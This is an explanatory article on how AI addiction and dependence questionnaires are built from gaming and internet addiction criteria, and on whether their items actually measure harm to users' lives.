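# Screening for AI addiction: how the questionnaires are built and whether they measure harm to people's lives

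## What counts as addiction when no substance is involved

AI addiction questionnaires are short forms on which people rate statements about how much they think about a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Character.AI, whether they have tried to cut down, and how they feel when they cannot use it. Researchers add up the answers and treat a high score as a sign of addiction, dependence or problematic use. Many of these questionnaires have appeared since 2023, and most are adapted from older ones about video games, social media or smartphones, which borrowed from psychiatric descriptions of gambling and drug addiction. The meaning of a score therefore depends on how psychologists and psychiatrists define addiction when no drug is involved.

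The usual term is behavioural addiction, which means a persistent pattern of impaired control over an activity, leading to functional impairment or distress. Impaired control means that someone repeatedly fails to limit or stop the activity despite wanting to. Functional impairment is a marked loss of the ability to carry on ordinary life, such as studying, holding a job, keeping up relationships, sleeping or looking after oneself. Distress is suffering severe enough to matter clinically, and someone can be in great distress while still going to work every day.

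Psychiatrists work from two manuals: the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, whose fifth edition (DSM-5) came out in 2013, and the *International Classification of Diseases* from the World Health Organization (WHO), now in its eleventh revision (ICD-11). According to *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys*, gambling disorder was the first behavioural addiction to gain official recognition, and DSM-5 placed it alongside the substance addictions.

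### Six components of addiction

Much of the vocabulary in the questionnaires comes from Mark Griffiths, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University. In *A 'components' model of addiction within a biopsychosocial framework*, Griffiths (2005) proposed judging whether people can literally be addicted to gambling, exercise or the internet by comparing the behaviour with established drug addictions. He named six components that he thought all addictions share: salience, mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. His examples come mostly from gamblers and smokers. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about people's own addictive use of chatbots. They found symptoms in 197 entries and sorted the symptoms largely by Griffiths's scheme.

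Salience means that the activity is the most important thing in a person's life and dominates their thoughts, feelings and behaviour. One Reddit user kept thinking about how to continue the countless stories they had started with chatbots. Salience was the most common symptom, appearing in 109 of the 197 entries (55%). Griffiths also described "reverse salience", giving the example of smokers who may hardly think about cigarettes when they can light up whenever they like, but think about nothing else on a 24-hour flight. A chatbot on a phone is just as portable as cigarettes, so a heavy user might not notice any preoccupation until the service goes down.

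People who show mood modification use the activity to get a buzz, or to calm or numb themselves. A Reddit user in Shen and colleagues' collection felt very stressed and found relief only in chatting with the AI.

Tolerance is the need for more of an activity to get the effect that a smaller amount once gave. Griffiths's evidence for it in gambling came from his own experiment with slot-machine players. Heart rates rose by about 22 beats a minute during play in both regular and non-regular players. Afterwards, the regular players' rates began to fall at once, while the others' did not change significantly. He inferred that regular players must gamble faster or more often to get the same high. Shen and colleagues list no cases of tolerance, so the chatbot example here is invented: a user who used to feel comforted after twenty minutes with a companion bot now needs three hours. Rising hours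 alone would not be enough to show tolerance, since someone whose employer has moved half the job onto ChatGPT also uses it more every month.

Withdrawal means the unpleasant feelings or physical effects a person has after stopping or suddenly cutting back. The user who found relief only in chatting also wrote that doing anything else made their chest hurt. The case is less clear for users of Replika, a companion app, who felt grief and anger after its makers removed erotic role-play. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, likens these reactions to withdrawal. But people also grieve for lost friends, and that grief isn't usually considered a symptom of addiction.

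Conflict can be with other people or within oneself. It includes damage to relationships, work, education and other pastimes, as well as wanting to stop and being unable to. One user spent whole days entering prompts and reading about their characters, and neglected their schoolwork. Conflict appeared in 63 entries (32%).

Relapse is returning to the old pattern after a period of abstinence or control. The user with the chest pain kept deleting the app and downloading it again.

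These percentages don't measure how common the symptoms are among chatbot users, because Shen and colleagues kept only self-reports of addiction. No clinician examined the people who wrote them.

Griffiths held that all six components must be present before a behaviour counts as an addiction. He questioned whether a person is really addicted if they can stop without ill effects, or if the activity conflicts with nothing else in their life. He distinguished healthy enthusiasms, which add to life, from addictions, which take away from it. The Reddit user who kept reinstalling the app reported five of the six components, so that account alone would not meet his definition of addiction.

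### The DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder

Neither manual uses Griffiths's rule. In DSM-5 the closest model for technology use is internet gaming disorder, which the American Psychiatric Association put in a section for conditions that need more research. It is still there, next to caffeine use disorder, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Gaming and Mental Health* (2026). The definition opens with a general clause, which *Symptoms of Internet Gaming Disorder in Youth* quotes: the gaming must be persistent and recurrent, "leading to clinically significant impairment or distress". Nine proposed criteria follow. In plain words they are:

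1. preoccupation with internet games
2. withdrawal symptoms, such as irritability, anxiety or sadness, when the games are taken away
3. tolerance, meaning a need to spend more and more time playing
4. failed attempts to control the gaming
5. loss of interest in earlier hobbies and entertainment
6. continued excessive play despite knowing about the psychosocial problems
7. deceiving family, therapists or others about the amount of play
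8. playing to escape or relieve a bad mood
9. endangering or losing an important relationship, job, or opportunity in education or a career

A person must meet five or more of these nine criteria within twelve months to qualify. Griffiths argued on OUPblog that his six components map directly onto the nine criteria, with preoccupation, for example, corresponding to salience. But he required all six components, whereas here a person can qualify with any of 256 different combinations of criteria, and two people can both qualify with only one criterion in common. The ninth criterion (a lost or endangered relationship, job or schooling) is missing from 93 of those combinations.

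Critics have objected to this variety. Nagata, Helmer and colleagues (2026) reply in *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* that most DSM-5 diagnoses share it. They add that the diagnosis requires significant distress or impairment as well as the symptom count.

### The ICD-11 definition of gaming disorder

In ICD-11, gaming disorder is a full diagnosis. The January 2026 version of the entry, available as Find-A-Code's *6C51 Gaming disorder*, has three features, and *Predictive power of the DSM-5 criteria for internet use disorder* stresses that a patient must show all of them:

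- impaired control over gaming, for example over when it starts, how long it lasts or when it ends
- increasing priority for gaming, until it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities
- continuing or escalating the gaming despite negative consequences

The pattern must also lead to "marked distress or significant impairment" at home, among friends, in study, at work or in another important part of life. It must normally be evident for at least twelve months, or less if the symptoms are severe and all other requirements are met. Tolerance, withdrawal and cravings are not required. *Gaming disorder* (Hadinata, Saunders and Stephens, 2026) reprints the additional clinical features from WHO's guidance, where these three appear only in softer form.

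ICD-11 generally emphasises functional impairment more than DSM-5 does, but under its main entry for gaming disorder, distress alone can be enough. Researchers often say that ICD-11 requires impairment and DSM-5 does not, which doesn't match the wording of that entry. The sub-entry for online gaming, Find-A-Code's *6C51.0 Gaming disorder, predominantly online*, names only significant impairment, as does the plain-language explanation in WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A player who suffers badly but still works and sleeps normally would therefore meet the main entry's requirement but not the sub-entry's.

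The firmer difference between ICD-11 and DSM-5 is where harm enters the definition. ICD-11 requires every patient to have let gaming crowd out other parts of life and to have continued despite negative consequences, in addition to having distress or impairment. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, describe its threshold as higher than DSM-5's, mainly because of the weight it gives to impairment. In DSM-5, damage to relationships or work is one of nine criteria, and a patient can qualify without it. The requirement of harm then depends on the general clause about distress or impairment at the top of the definition, which a questionnaire with one question per criterion can easily omit.

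Far fewer people count as having a gaming disorder if they must report distress as well as meet five of the nine criteria. *Internet Gaming Disorder*, a paper in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, reports four surveys of 18,932 people, with questions on the nine criteria and a separate one on significant distress. In the first survey, of Americans aged 18 to 24, 2.8% met five or more criteria, but only 1.0% met five or more and reported distress. Across the four surveys, between 17% and 37% of the people who met five or more criteria reported distress. The true share of cases may be a little higher, because the disorder's definition accepts impairment in place of distress and the diagnosis in these surveys did not. Even so, most people who met five criteria were probably not suffering much from their gaming.

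### Problematic use and dependence

Two weaker terms often replace "addiction". "Problematic use" means use linked to some harm or loss of control, without implying a disorder. "Dependence" means relying on a tool or feeling a need for it, whether or not this causes harm. An office worker who drafts every letter with a chatbot depends on it much as she depends on a spell-checker.

Published work does not keep to these meanings. Nagata and colleagues point out that some researchers use "problematic" gaming only for harm below the level of a disorder, while others use it for the disorder too. Vasiliu defines dependence on chatbots as psychological reliance that need not involve loss of control or well-defined impairment. He then draws a pyramid in which dependence sits above problematic use and includes it. The pyramid does not fit the definition well, because if a person can depend on a chatbot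 without being harmed, dependence is not a more severe form of harmful use.

Demetrovics, Czakó and colleagues (2026), in *Are you on the internet or using screen-based devices?*, propose replacing "addiction" with "problematic use" altogether. They are also wary of the term "smartphone addiction", because the problem is particular applications rather than the phone.

### Screening and diagnosis

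A screening questionnaire is a short self-report form used to identify people who may need a full assessment. People who score at or above its cut-off count as likely cases. It does not provide a diagnosis, which requires a clinician to establish what has happened in the person's life and whether something else explains it better. The ICD-11 guidance on gaming disorder, for example, excludes gaming explained by another mental disorder, a substance or a medication.

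Hadinata and colleagues work through such a case for Australian family doctors. Ben, a 22-year-old law student, is failing exams and keeps a diary for a week. He games until four or six in the morning on several nights, misses lectures and gets thrown out of a tutorial after a fight. He also drinks 12 to 24 cans of beer a day, which a questionnaire only about gaming would not have picked up. Hadinata and colleagues conclude that he meets the ICD-11 criteria for gaming disorder, but they also want him assessed for alcohol use disorder and warn against diagnosing a mood disorder too soon.

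In a Korean study, most of the children and adolescents who screened positive did not qualify for a diagnosis. *Clinical Characteristics of Diagnosis for Internet Gaming Disorder* (Jo, Bhang and colleagues, 2019) covered 188 who had scored above the cut-off on at least one internet or smartphone addiction questionnaire. Clinicians then interviewed each child and a caregiver. Seventy-three met enough DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder, and 12 of those also met the ICD-11 definition. The other 115 met neither.

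Jo and colleagues applied ICD-11 strictly. They required all four interview items (loss of control, loss of interest in other things, continued overuse and functional impairment) and did not accept distress as a substitute, which must have kept the figure of 12 low. The two manuals sometimes give closer results. In *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis*, 91 participants met the DSM-5 criteria for gaming disorder and 80 met the ICD-11 criteria.

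### From internet addiction to AI addiction

Nagata and colleagues trace the idea that machines could be addictive to "Junk Time Junkies", a 1983 school counselling journal article about students and video games. In the 1990s, researchers began to assess gaming with the DSM criteria for pathological gambling.

The American psychologist Kimberly Young adapted the gambling criteria for the internet. Her *Internet Addiction* (1998) introduced an eight-question form, which she used to classify 396 people as dependent internet users and 100 as non-dependent. Five yes answers made a person "addicted", a threshold she also took from gambling. Young cautioned that the form needed further study. She also noted that people can explain away heavy use by saying they need the internet for study or work, a difficulty that applies at least as much to chatbots. *Bio-psychosocial factors of children and adolescents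 with internet gaming disorder* notes that neither this form nor her later, better-known Internet Addiction Test covers all nine of the criteria that the DSM-5 later set out.

DSM-5 gave the makers of gaming questionnaires a common list of criteria, and they produced many questionnaires. One review of 320 studies, which Nagata and colleagues summarise, found many conceptually similar tools and no gold standard. There are also scales for smartphone use, and Jo and colleagues used several of them to recruit their 188 children. Researchers have since applied the gaming criteria to social media, as in the study that compared the two manuals.

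Researchers next turned to chatbots. Vasiliu counted at least seven questionnaires on problematic chatbot use, each supported by only a few studies. One of them, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, has 11 items on topics such as preoccupation, loss of control and functional impairment. Its developers tested it on 1,040 adults in Taiwan.

Neither ICD-11 nor DSM-5 lists a disorder of AI use. The addictive behaviours in WHO's *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* (2024) are gambling disorder, gaming disorder and two residual categories for anything else. DSM-5 and its 2022 text revision recognise gambling disorder but list internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. Whether heavy chatbot use could ever meet such criteria is disputed. Unlike the makers of gaming questionnaires, the makers of AI questionnaires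 have no official diagnosis to check their scores against.

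## Deciding what the questionnaire should measure

Before writing any questions, a designer has to choose a construct, which is what the questionnaire is supposed to measure. This choice determines which items (individual questions or statements) belong in the questionnaire, who should score high, and what sort of harm high scores should go with. AI addiction has no official diagnosis to copy, and people use chatbots for coursework, programming, decisions, role-play and company, so different teams have measured quite different things under the same name.

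### Compulsive use, over-reliance and emotional dependence

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on problematic AI use into three strands, each with its own construct.

Compulsive use is the closest of these to behavioural addiction, because it centres on impaired control. A typical item, from the randomised trial *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), is "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success." The harms to look for are much the same as with gaming, such as lost sleep. One study reviewed by Dagnino and colleagues found more sleep disturbance among compulsive ChatGPT users, though the reviewers caution that such findings don't show whether the compulsive use or the poor sleep came first.

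Cognitive over-reliance means handing so much thinking to an AI system that one's own skill or judgement suffers. The undergraduates in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* rated the statement "I often ask AI for answers directly without thinking for myself first". People can lose skills this way without using AI compulsively. An accountant who never opens ChatGPT outside office hours could still forget how to check a balance sheet. In another study in the review, students who had worked with AI assistance did markedly worse at problem-solving and coding once they lost access to it. This is weaker evidence of lost skill than it seems, because anyone does worse for a while after losing a familiar tool.

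Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort, company or a sense of being understood. The trial measured it with items such as "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness." The worry is that dependent users will withdraw from other people, but Dagnino and colleagues found little research on how emotional attachment to chatbots affects users' relationships and social skills.

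A designer can score the constructs separately or add them together. The trial measured emotional dependence with five items and problematic use with a separate eleven, so a participant could score high on one and low on the other. The AIDep-22, a 22-item scale for Chinese undergraduates, covers emotional dependence, reliance on AI for tasks, reliance on AI for thinking, and loss of control. *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates* adapted the items on emotional dependence and loss of control from mobile phone addiction scales. Each of the four parts has its own subscore, but if a study reports only the total, readers cannot distinguish a student who is attached to a chatbot from one who copies homework out of it.

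### How researchers' definitions compare with their items

Dagnino and colleagues searched the academic databases Web of Science and Scopus in July 2025. From 1,664 records, they kept 37 peer-reviewed studies in English that reported original data on generative AI or on "AI" in general. Three of the studies appeared in 2023, 13 in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Seventeen came from China. Twenty used college or university students, so researchers know far more about students under academic pressure than about other groups, such as lonely adults who use companion apps.

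The reviewers recorded what each team said it was studying. Then, where they could get hold of the items, they judged what those items actually measured. Counting the studies in each cell of their table gives the following:

| Construct the researchers named | Items measured compulsive use | Items measured over-reliance | Items measured emotional dependence | Mixed, undefined or not retrievable |
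|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use or addiction | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Cognitive over-reliance | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Emotional dependence | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| None defined | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The table covers 31 studies, three of which appear twice. Researchers named a construct in 29 of the 34 entries, but the questionnaire items matched it in only ten of those. The mismatch is worst for emotional dependence, where four of the six entries used addiction items. Some studies borrowed items from scales unrelated to chatbots, including one on AI friendship apps that took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

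The clearest example of a mixed scale comes from a 2025 study of college students' learning by Long, Wang and Zhang. They described AI dependence mainly as behaviour, and some of their items fit that description, such as "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT". Others are about attachment ("ChatGPT is like an intimate friend"), and one, "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", hardly describes a problem. A student who has simply given up on search engines gains points from that last item, and nobody can tell from the total score whether a student's points came from this preference, from attachment or from difficulty stopping.

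Dagnino and colleagues describe three recurring weaknesses, the first of which is combining separate dimensions in one score like this. The second is that items often don't closely match their label. For example, the "functional dependence" part of the Large Language Model Dependence Scale largely measures trust in what the AI writes. In another study, the dependence items overlapped with the questions on anxiety about AI, so the two scores were bound to rise together to some extent.

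The third weakness is that researchers validate a scale for one construct and then reuse it for another. One frequently reused scale, Dependence on AI, has five parts that include seeking external validation and fear of becoming obsolete. Later teams used it to study compulsive use and over-reliance. "AI dependence" may therefore refer to different things in two papers that use the same form.

Newer studies continue to reuse existing questionnaires. *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* uses nine of the 22 AIDep-22 items and defines dependency as perceived cognitive and functional reliance on AI in academic activities, but the nine items also include difficulty reducing AI use and anxiety or stress when working without it. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) describes the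 eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale as drawing on smartphone and social media addiction frameworks and covering use that begins to interfere with everyday functioning. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* uses the same scale but interprets its scores as degree of reliance, and explicitly not as evidence of addiction or problematic use.

The exact counts in the table should be read with some caution, because the reviewers say that others might judge the items differently, and their own sorting isn't fully consistent. Of the four studies that used the Dependence on AI scale, they put one under over-reliance and three under mixed or undefined. A stricter or more lenient reader would classify several studies differently, but only a very lenient one would find that most of the definitions and items agree.

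The reviewers attribute all three weaknesses to the habit of borrowing criteria from behavioural addiction, which leads designers to assume that AI use has the structure of gambling or gaming instead of testing whether it does. The reviewers also think that much "AI dependence" may be sensible delegation, like using a calculator, and they want new scales to separate how much people use AI from whether it impairs or distresses them. For example, the generative AI dependence scale by Zhang, Leng and Xu includes "I use GAI more frequently" and an item about intending to use generative AI more to improve performance, alongside five items on withdrawal symptoms. An ambitious employee who had just taken a ChatGPT course would score points on the first two items even if using AI caused them no impairment or distress.

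### Separating reliance on a tool from attachment to it

In *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) argued that people depend on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in ways that addiction criteria describe poorly, and that this dependency is not necessarily a dysfunction. They wrote 26 items about personal relevance, one-sided bonds with the chatbot, productivity, and reliance in making decisions, and tested them on 526 British users, all of whom used an LLM almost daily or said they depended on one significantly.

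The researchers looked for items that people tended to answer alike and kept 12, in two groups of six. Instrumental dependency is relying on the LLM for decisions and mental work, with items such as "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy." Relationship dependency is treating the LLM as a companion, as in "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion." Each group has its own score, which Tran and colleagues consider an advantage because a single score may be the same for someone who uses an LLM heavily to save time and someone who uses it to cope with loneliness.

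The British results support separating relationship dependency from instrumental dependency, each scored from 6 to 36. People who spoke to their chatbot as well as typing scored about five points higher on relationship dependency than people who only typed, but only about two and a half points higher on instrumental dependency. Frequent use was more closely associated with instrumental dependency.

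The argument that LLM dependency differs from internet addiction is weaker. Yankouskaya and colleagues note that the items they dropped resembled familiar addiction symptoms, such as loss of control over time, and take this as a sign that LLM dependency is something new. But seven of the 14 dropped items, including one about spending exactly the time one needs and no more, were reverse-worded, meaning that agreement counted as *less* dependency. Only one of the eight reverse-worded items was kept, which suggests that the others may have been dropped because of their wording rather than their subject. The final scale still includes an item about losing track of time while immersed in the chatbot, which was worded in the ordinary direction.

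Translations of LLM-D12 gave similar results. Tran and colleagues gave the Spanish version to 386 people and found that the one remaining reverse-worded item, which includes the words "I use it solely as a tool", had the weakest link to its group. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, tested 387 people and removed that item, leaving 11. Both translations reproduced the two groups of items, as an earlier Arabic version had, but the Spanish answers fitted the two-group model less well than the British ones.

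Coşkun Aslan and colleagues also found no link between dependency and need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They suggest that users may be delegating strategically rather than out of mental laziness. The finding is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, because it doesn't show whether delegating helped the users.

The LLM-D12 measures how, and how strongly, someone relies on a chatbot, so a high score doesn't show whether the reliance is bad for them. One relationship item even describes a benefit, that the model makes socialising more engaging. Yankouskaya and colleagues blur this distinction when they define instrumental dependency as a form of "overreliance", a word that implies the reliance is excessive.

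### Measuring emotional dependence alone

Another option is to measure only one construct. In *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026) present a five-item scale, the AIED, which they say isolates emotional dependency from task use and time spent. A longer account, *Emotional dependence on AI chatbots*, describes the items as covering comfort, emotional relief and feeling understood. The developers tested six items on 5,855 Chinese adolescents and dropped one that performed poorly.

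Leaving out hours of use is an improvement. A teenager who spends a whole evening on chemistry homework with a chatbot gets no points for it, while one who turns to it for ten minutes after every quarrel at home may score high.

AIED doesn't fully isolate the kind of reliance it is meant to measure. Its scores had a correlation of 0.67 with a general measure of chatbot dependence, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. That is a lot of overlap for a scale meant to pick out something separate. The overlap may partly reflect kinds of reliance that really do occur together. Scores on the two halves of LLM-D12 are also correlated, and Dagnino and colleagues suggest that people who start using AI for practical tasks may slide into emotional engagement without noticing. A narrow scale can still be useful in that case, but a high score on it doesn't rule out the other kinds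 of reliance.

Even when designers set out to measure emotional dependence, they differ on how severe it has to be. Feeling comforted by a chatbot is much milder than the "unbearable emptiness" in the trial's list. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* adapts the craving items from a scale about dependence on romantic partners, replacing the partner with AI. A lonely adolescent who feels better after a chat could plausibly score high on the AIED and low on the other two without being harmed.

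### People who call themselves dependent

All these designers decided for themselves what dependence means. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked users instead. In summer 2025 they surveyed 290 people aged 18 to 25 in the United States who used a general-purpose chatbot at least weekly. They recruited respondents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and through an internal newsletter for interns. Respondents explained in their own words what AI dependence is, described how they or people they knew behaved, and rated how far they agreed that they were dependent themselves. Seventy-four agreed somewhat or strongly, and the other 216 were neutral or disagreed.

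Everyone also rated items from existing scales, including the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, an AI dependence scale adapted from one for smartphones, and a scale of emotional dependence. Milton and colleagues made small changes to the scales, such as adding the word "chatbot" and removing overlapping items. They first checked whether the answers to each item rose with people's ratings of their own dependence. Then they compared the two groups, and counted a difference only if it was large and statistically significant after correcting for the many comparisons.

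Several items did separate the groups, but the dependent group still mostly disagreed with them. The table gives the median answer, which is the middle one when all answers are put in order. The lowest possible answer is 1.

| Item | Highest possible answer | Dependent group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming fully absorbed when using a chatbot | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Always needing chatbots to be available | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
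| Relying too much on chatbots | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Feeling uneasy, anxious or upset without them | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Being emotionally dependent on them | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Finding it difficult to control use | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Losing sleep through excessive use | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Damage to relationships | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Both groups' overall scores were on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale. The self-described dependent users typically used a chatbot several times a day, compared with several times a week for the other group, but their sessions did not differ in length. They also liked AI more and were keener to use it in their daily lives and jobs.

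Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales are out of step with what users experience as dependence. But people who rated themselves as more dependent tended to give higher answers on the items about reliance and emotional need that separated the groups, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The scales therefore put people in roughly the same order as their own ratings, and the disagreement is mostly about how serious the problem is. The medians may also hide a minority who were badly affected. At least half of the dependent group gave the lowest answer on sleep, but a few of the others may have been sleeping very badly.

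In their written answers, participants described dependence mainly as frequent use for almost everything, a drive for efficiency, and delegation, by which they meant handing over the thinking. One dependent user had relied completely on AI to pass a maths class. Another felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. An observer knew a parent who had asked a chatbot when their children should get up and go to bed. Others used chatbots to sort through their emotions or work out how to handle a relationship.

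Many thought they were losing abilities as a result. A programmer who now reviewed more code than they wrote had noticed their coding skills getting worse. One student reported getting better grades but learning less. Some had begun to doubt themselves, including one who felt almost helpless without a chatbot despite knowing they could learn without one.

On one reading, the scales miss a real problem, because most of their items come from research on addiction and few would detect a lost skill. The student with better grades could honestly answer that chatbots don't interfere with school, and a questionnaire built around failing exams and missed deadlines would record nothing wrong.

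On the other reading, people use the word "dependent" loosely. Milton and colleagues encouraged a broad sense of the word to avoid leading people towards negative answers, pointing out that people are also "dependent" on glasses to see. The answers fit that sense rather well, since the typical user who called themselves dependent had no trouble controlling their use, lost no sleep over it, and did not agree that they relied on chatbots too much. That sounds more like someone who finds a tool indispensable than someone with a disorder.

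Which reading is right depends on the construct. For compulsive use, the looser meaning of "dependent" is the better explanation, since most of these people denied the things that define it. They may have played down their problems, but that seems less likely because they were anonymous and had already called themselves dependent. The study offers little evidence about emotional dependence, because only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. The scales seem most likely to be missing problems with over-reliance, although Milton and colleagues collected people's impressions of their skills and did not test them. To find out whether the programmer has got worse, researchers would need to give a coding test without the chatbot and compare the results with those of programmers who never delegated the work.

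## Writing the questions

Once designers have chosen a construct, they collect more items than they need, known as an item pool, by borrowing statements from older questionnaires or writing new ones. They then interview users, have experts review the items, try the draft on a small group, and discard most of the pool, keeping the items that work well. The makers of several AI questionnaires instead took a finished scale for another technology and changed the name of the technology.

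### From an item pool to a finished form

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed most of these steps to make a questionnaire for Chinese college students, described in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*. They based an 11-question interview on Griffiths's six components and on existing questionnaires about smartphones, social media, short videos, gaming and the internet. They first tried the interview on four master's students.

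The researchers asked 64 students to rate how dependent they felt on conversational AI, from 1 to 9, and interviewed the 31 who scored above the average of 7.88. These students described the familiar addiction symptoms, but also "virtual intimacy" with the chatbot and "cognitive outsourcing", meaning they had become lazy about thinking and relied on AI to process information. Everyone interviewed felt highly dependent. It would have been useful to also interview heavy users who felt in control, because designers need statements that distinguish troubled users from untroubled ones.

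Six doctoral students in psychology then wrote, cut and reworded statements until they had 51, sorted under eight headings. (The numbers reported for the headings add up to 50.) Withdrawal and relapse had eight statements each, virtual intimacy had five, and cognitive outsourcing had four. Of the 620 students who filled in this draft, 547 gave usable answers.

Chen and colleagues looked for weak items in two rounds. In the first, they compared students whose total scores were in the top 27% with those in the bottom 27%, and would have dropped any item that the two groups answered alike. All 51 items passed, which is easy to do because every item counts towards the total that defines the groups. In the second round, they looked for clusters of items that students tended to answer in similar ways. They dropped items that fitted no cluster or more than one, and clusters of fewer than three items.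 Twenty items remained, in four clusters: uncontrollability, withdrawal, mood modification and negative impact.

Neither virtual intimacy nor cognitive outsourcing has its own group of items in the final version, even though Chen and colleagues had criticised earlier scales for overlooking cognitive outsourcing. Part of the reason may be that these subjects started with so few items. A subject with four items can have too few left to form a group after two deletions, while one with eight can still form a group after five.

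Expert review and piloting are often modest. *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students* adapted eight items from work on internet, smartphone and other technology use. Two education researchers and two public health researchers checked the items for relevance and clarity, and 32 undergraduates tried them out, which led to minor wording changes. Reviewers like these can spot a confusing sentence, but a clinician who treats addiction would be better placed to judge whether an item distinguishes a student with an addiction from one who is just busy.

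Designers can also run cognitive interviews, in which people explain what they take each item to mean. In *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026) held 20 of these interviews after five translators had put the items into Turkish, five others had translated them back into English, and three experts had checked that the meaning was the same. They made only small changes after the interviews. This kind of checking is good at catching bad translations, but translators try to preserve each item's meaning, so a badly conceived item will usually keep its flaws in the new language.

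### Where the AI items came from

According to Chen and colleagues, the six-item Problematic Use of Conversational AI scale (PUCAI-6) adapts the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale to chatbots. The Bergen scale has one item for each of Griffiths's six components. *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* and *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* then replaced "conversational AI" with "generative AI", a term that also covers image generators and coding tools.

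An item's meaning can change when it is adapted from social media to AI. The Bergen scale includes "I increasingly crave using social media", and the adapted PUCAI-6 has an item about feeling an urge to use generative AI "more and more". A programmer whose employer has just bought a good coding assistant might well agree with the second item and mean only that the assistant saves time.

Vasiliu traces several other questionnaires to similar sources. The Generative Artificial Intelligence Addiction scale (GAA-3) derives from a scale for addiction to WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and covers loss of control, preoccupation and functional impairment. The AI Dependence Scale consists of five core symptoms of smartphone addiction, reworded for AI. Its makers, who studied Chinese adolescents, added 12 separate items on why people use AI: to escape, for company, for entertainment or to get things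 done. With these items, researchers can check whether a high scorer uses AI mostly for homework or to avoid feeling miserable.

The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has similar origins. People rate each of its statements from 1 to 7, including one about feeling anxious or uncomfortable without chatbots.

The Dependence on AI scale covers a wider range of subjects, but it has only one statement for each of its five parts. Its makers tested it on 528 university students.

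Borrowing from older questionnaires lets researchers start from items that have already been tried on many people, and makes it easier to compare chatbots with social media or games. Vasiliu objects that the reasoning can become circular when researchers take items modelled on addiction, find that some people agree with them, and conclude that AI addiction exists.

Borrowing items from questionnaires about other technologies doesn't guarantee high scores, because people can reject those items. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, the young Americans who called themselves dependent mostly did. But borrowing does limit the problems that researchers can find. Gaming questionnaires didn't need an item about forgetting how to write an essay, so a designer who adapts one by changing only the name of the technology won't ask about that problem.

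### The eleven items of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) closely follows the DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prints all 11 items as used in its trial, with "chatbot" as the technology. The table shortens the items, groups them by topic and lists the gaming criterion each one resembles.

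| Item, in short | What it is about | Closest DSM-5 gaming criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts about the chatbot constantly linger | Thought | Preoccupation |
| Often opens the chatbot without having meant to | Habit | None |
| Spends more and more time on it | Habit | Tolerance |
| Gets anxious or irritable when unable to use it | Mood | Withdrawal |
| Turns to it to relieve helplessness or anxiety | Mood | Escape from a bad mood |
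| Has tried to cut down without success | Control | Failed attempts at control |
| Has deceived family, friends or therapists about use | Concealment | Deception |
| Has lost interest in activities once enjoyed | Harm to life | Loss of interest |
| Puts off necessary tasks | Harm to life | None |
| Spends excessive time on it despite problems | Harm to life | Continued use despite problems |
| Is short of sleep | Harm to life | None |

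The questionnaire has counterparts to eight of the nine gaming criteria, and its item on deception still includes therapists among the people deceived. It has no counterpart to the ninth criterion, which is endangering or losing an important relationship, job, or opportunity in education or a career. The nearest item is about putting off tasks, which is a much milder problem.

Four of the 11 items concern harm to the person's life, and some of these are vague. Being short of sleep is a definite harm, but putting off tasks could mean anything from a late tax return to a failed degree, and the item about problems doesn't specify what they are. Another reader might sort a few items differently, for example by counting opening the AI without planning to as poor control, but would struggle to find many more than four that describe harm.

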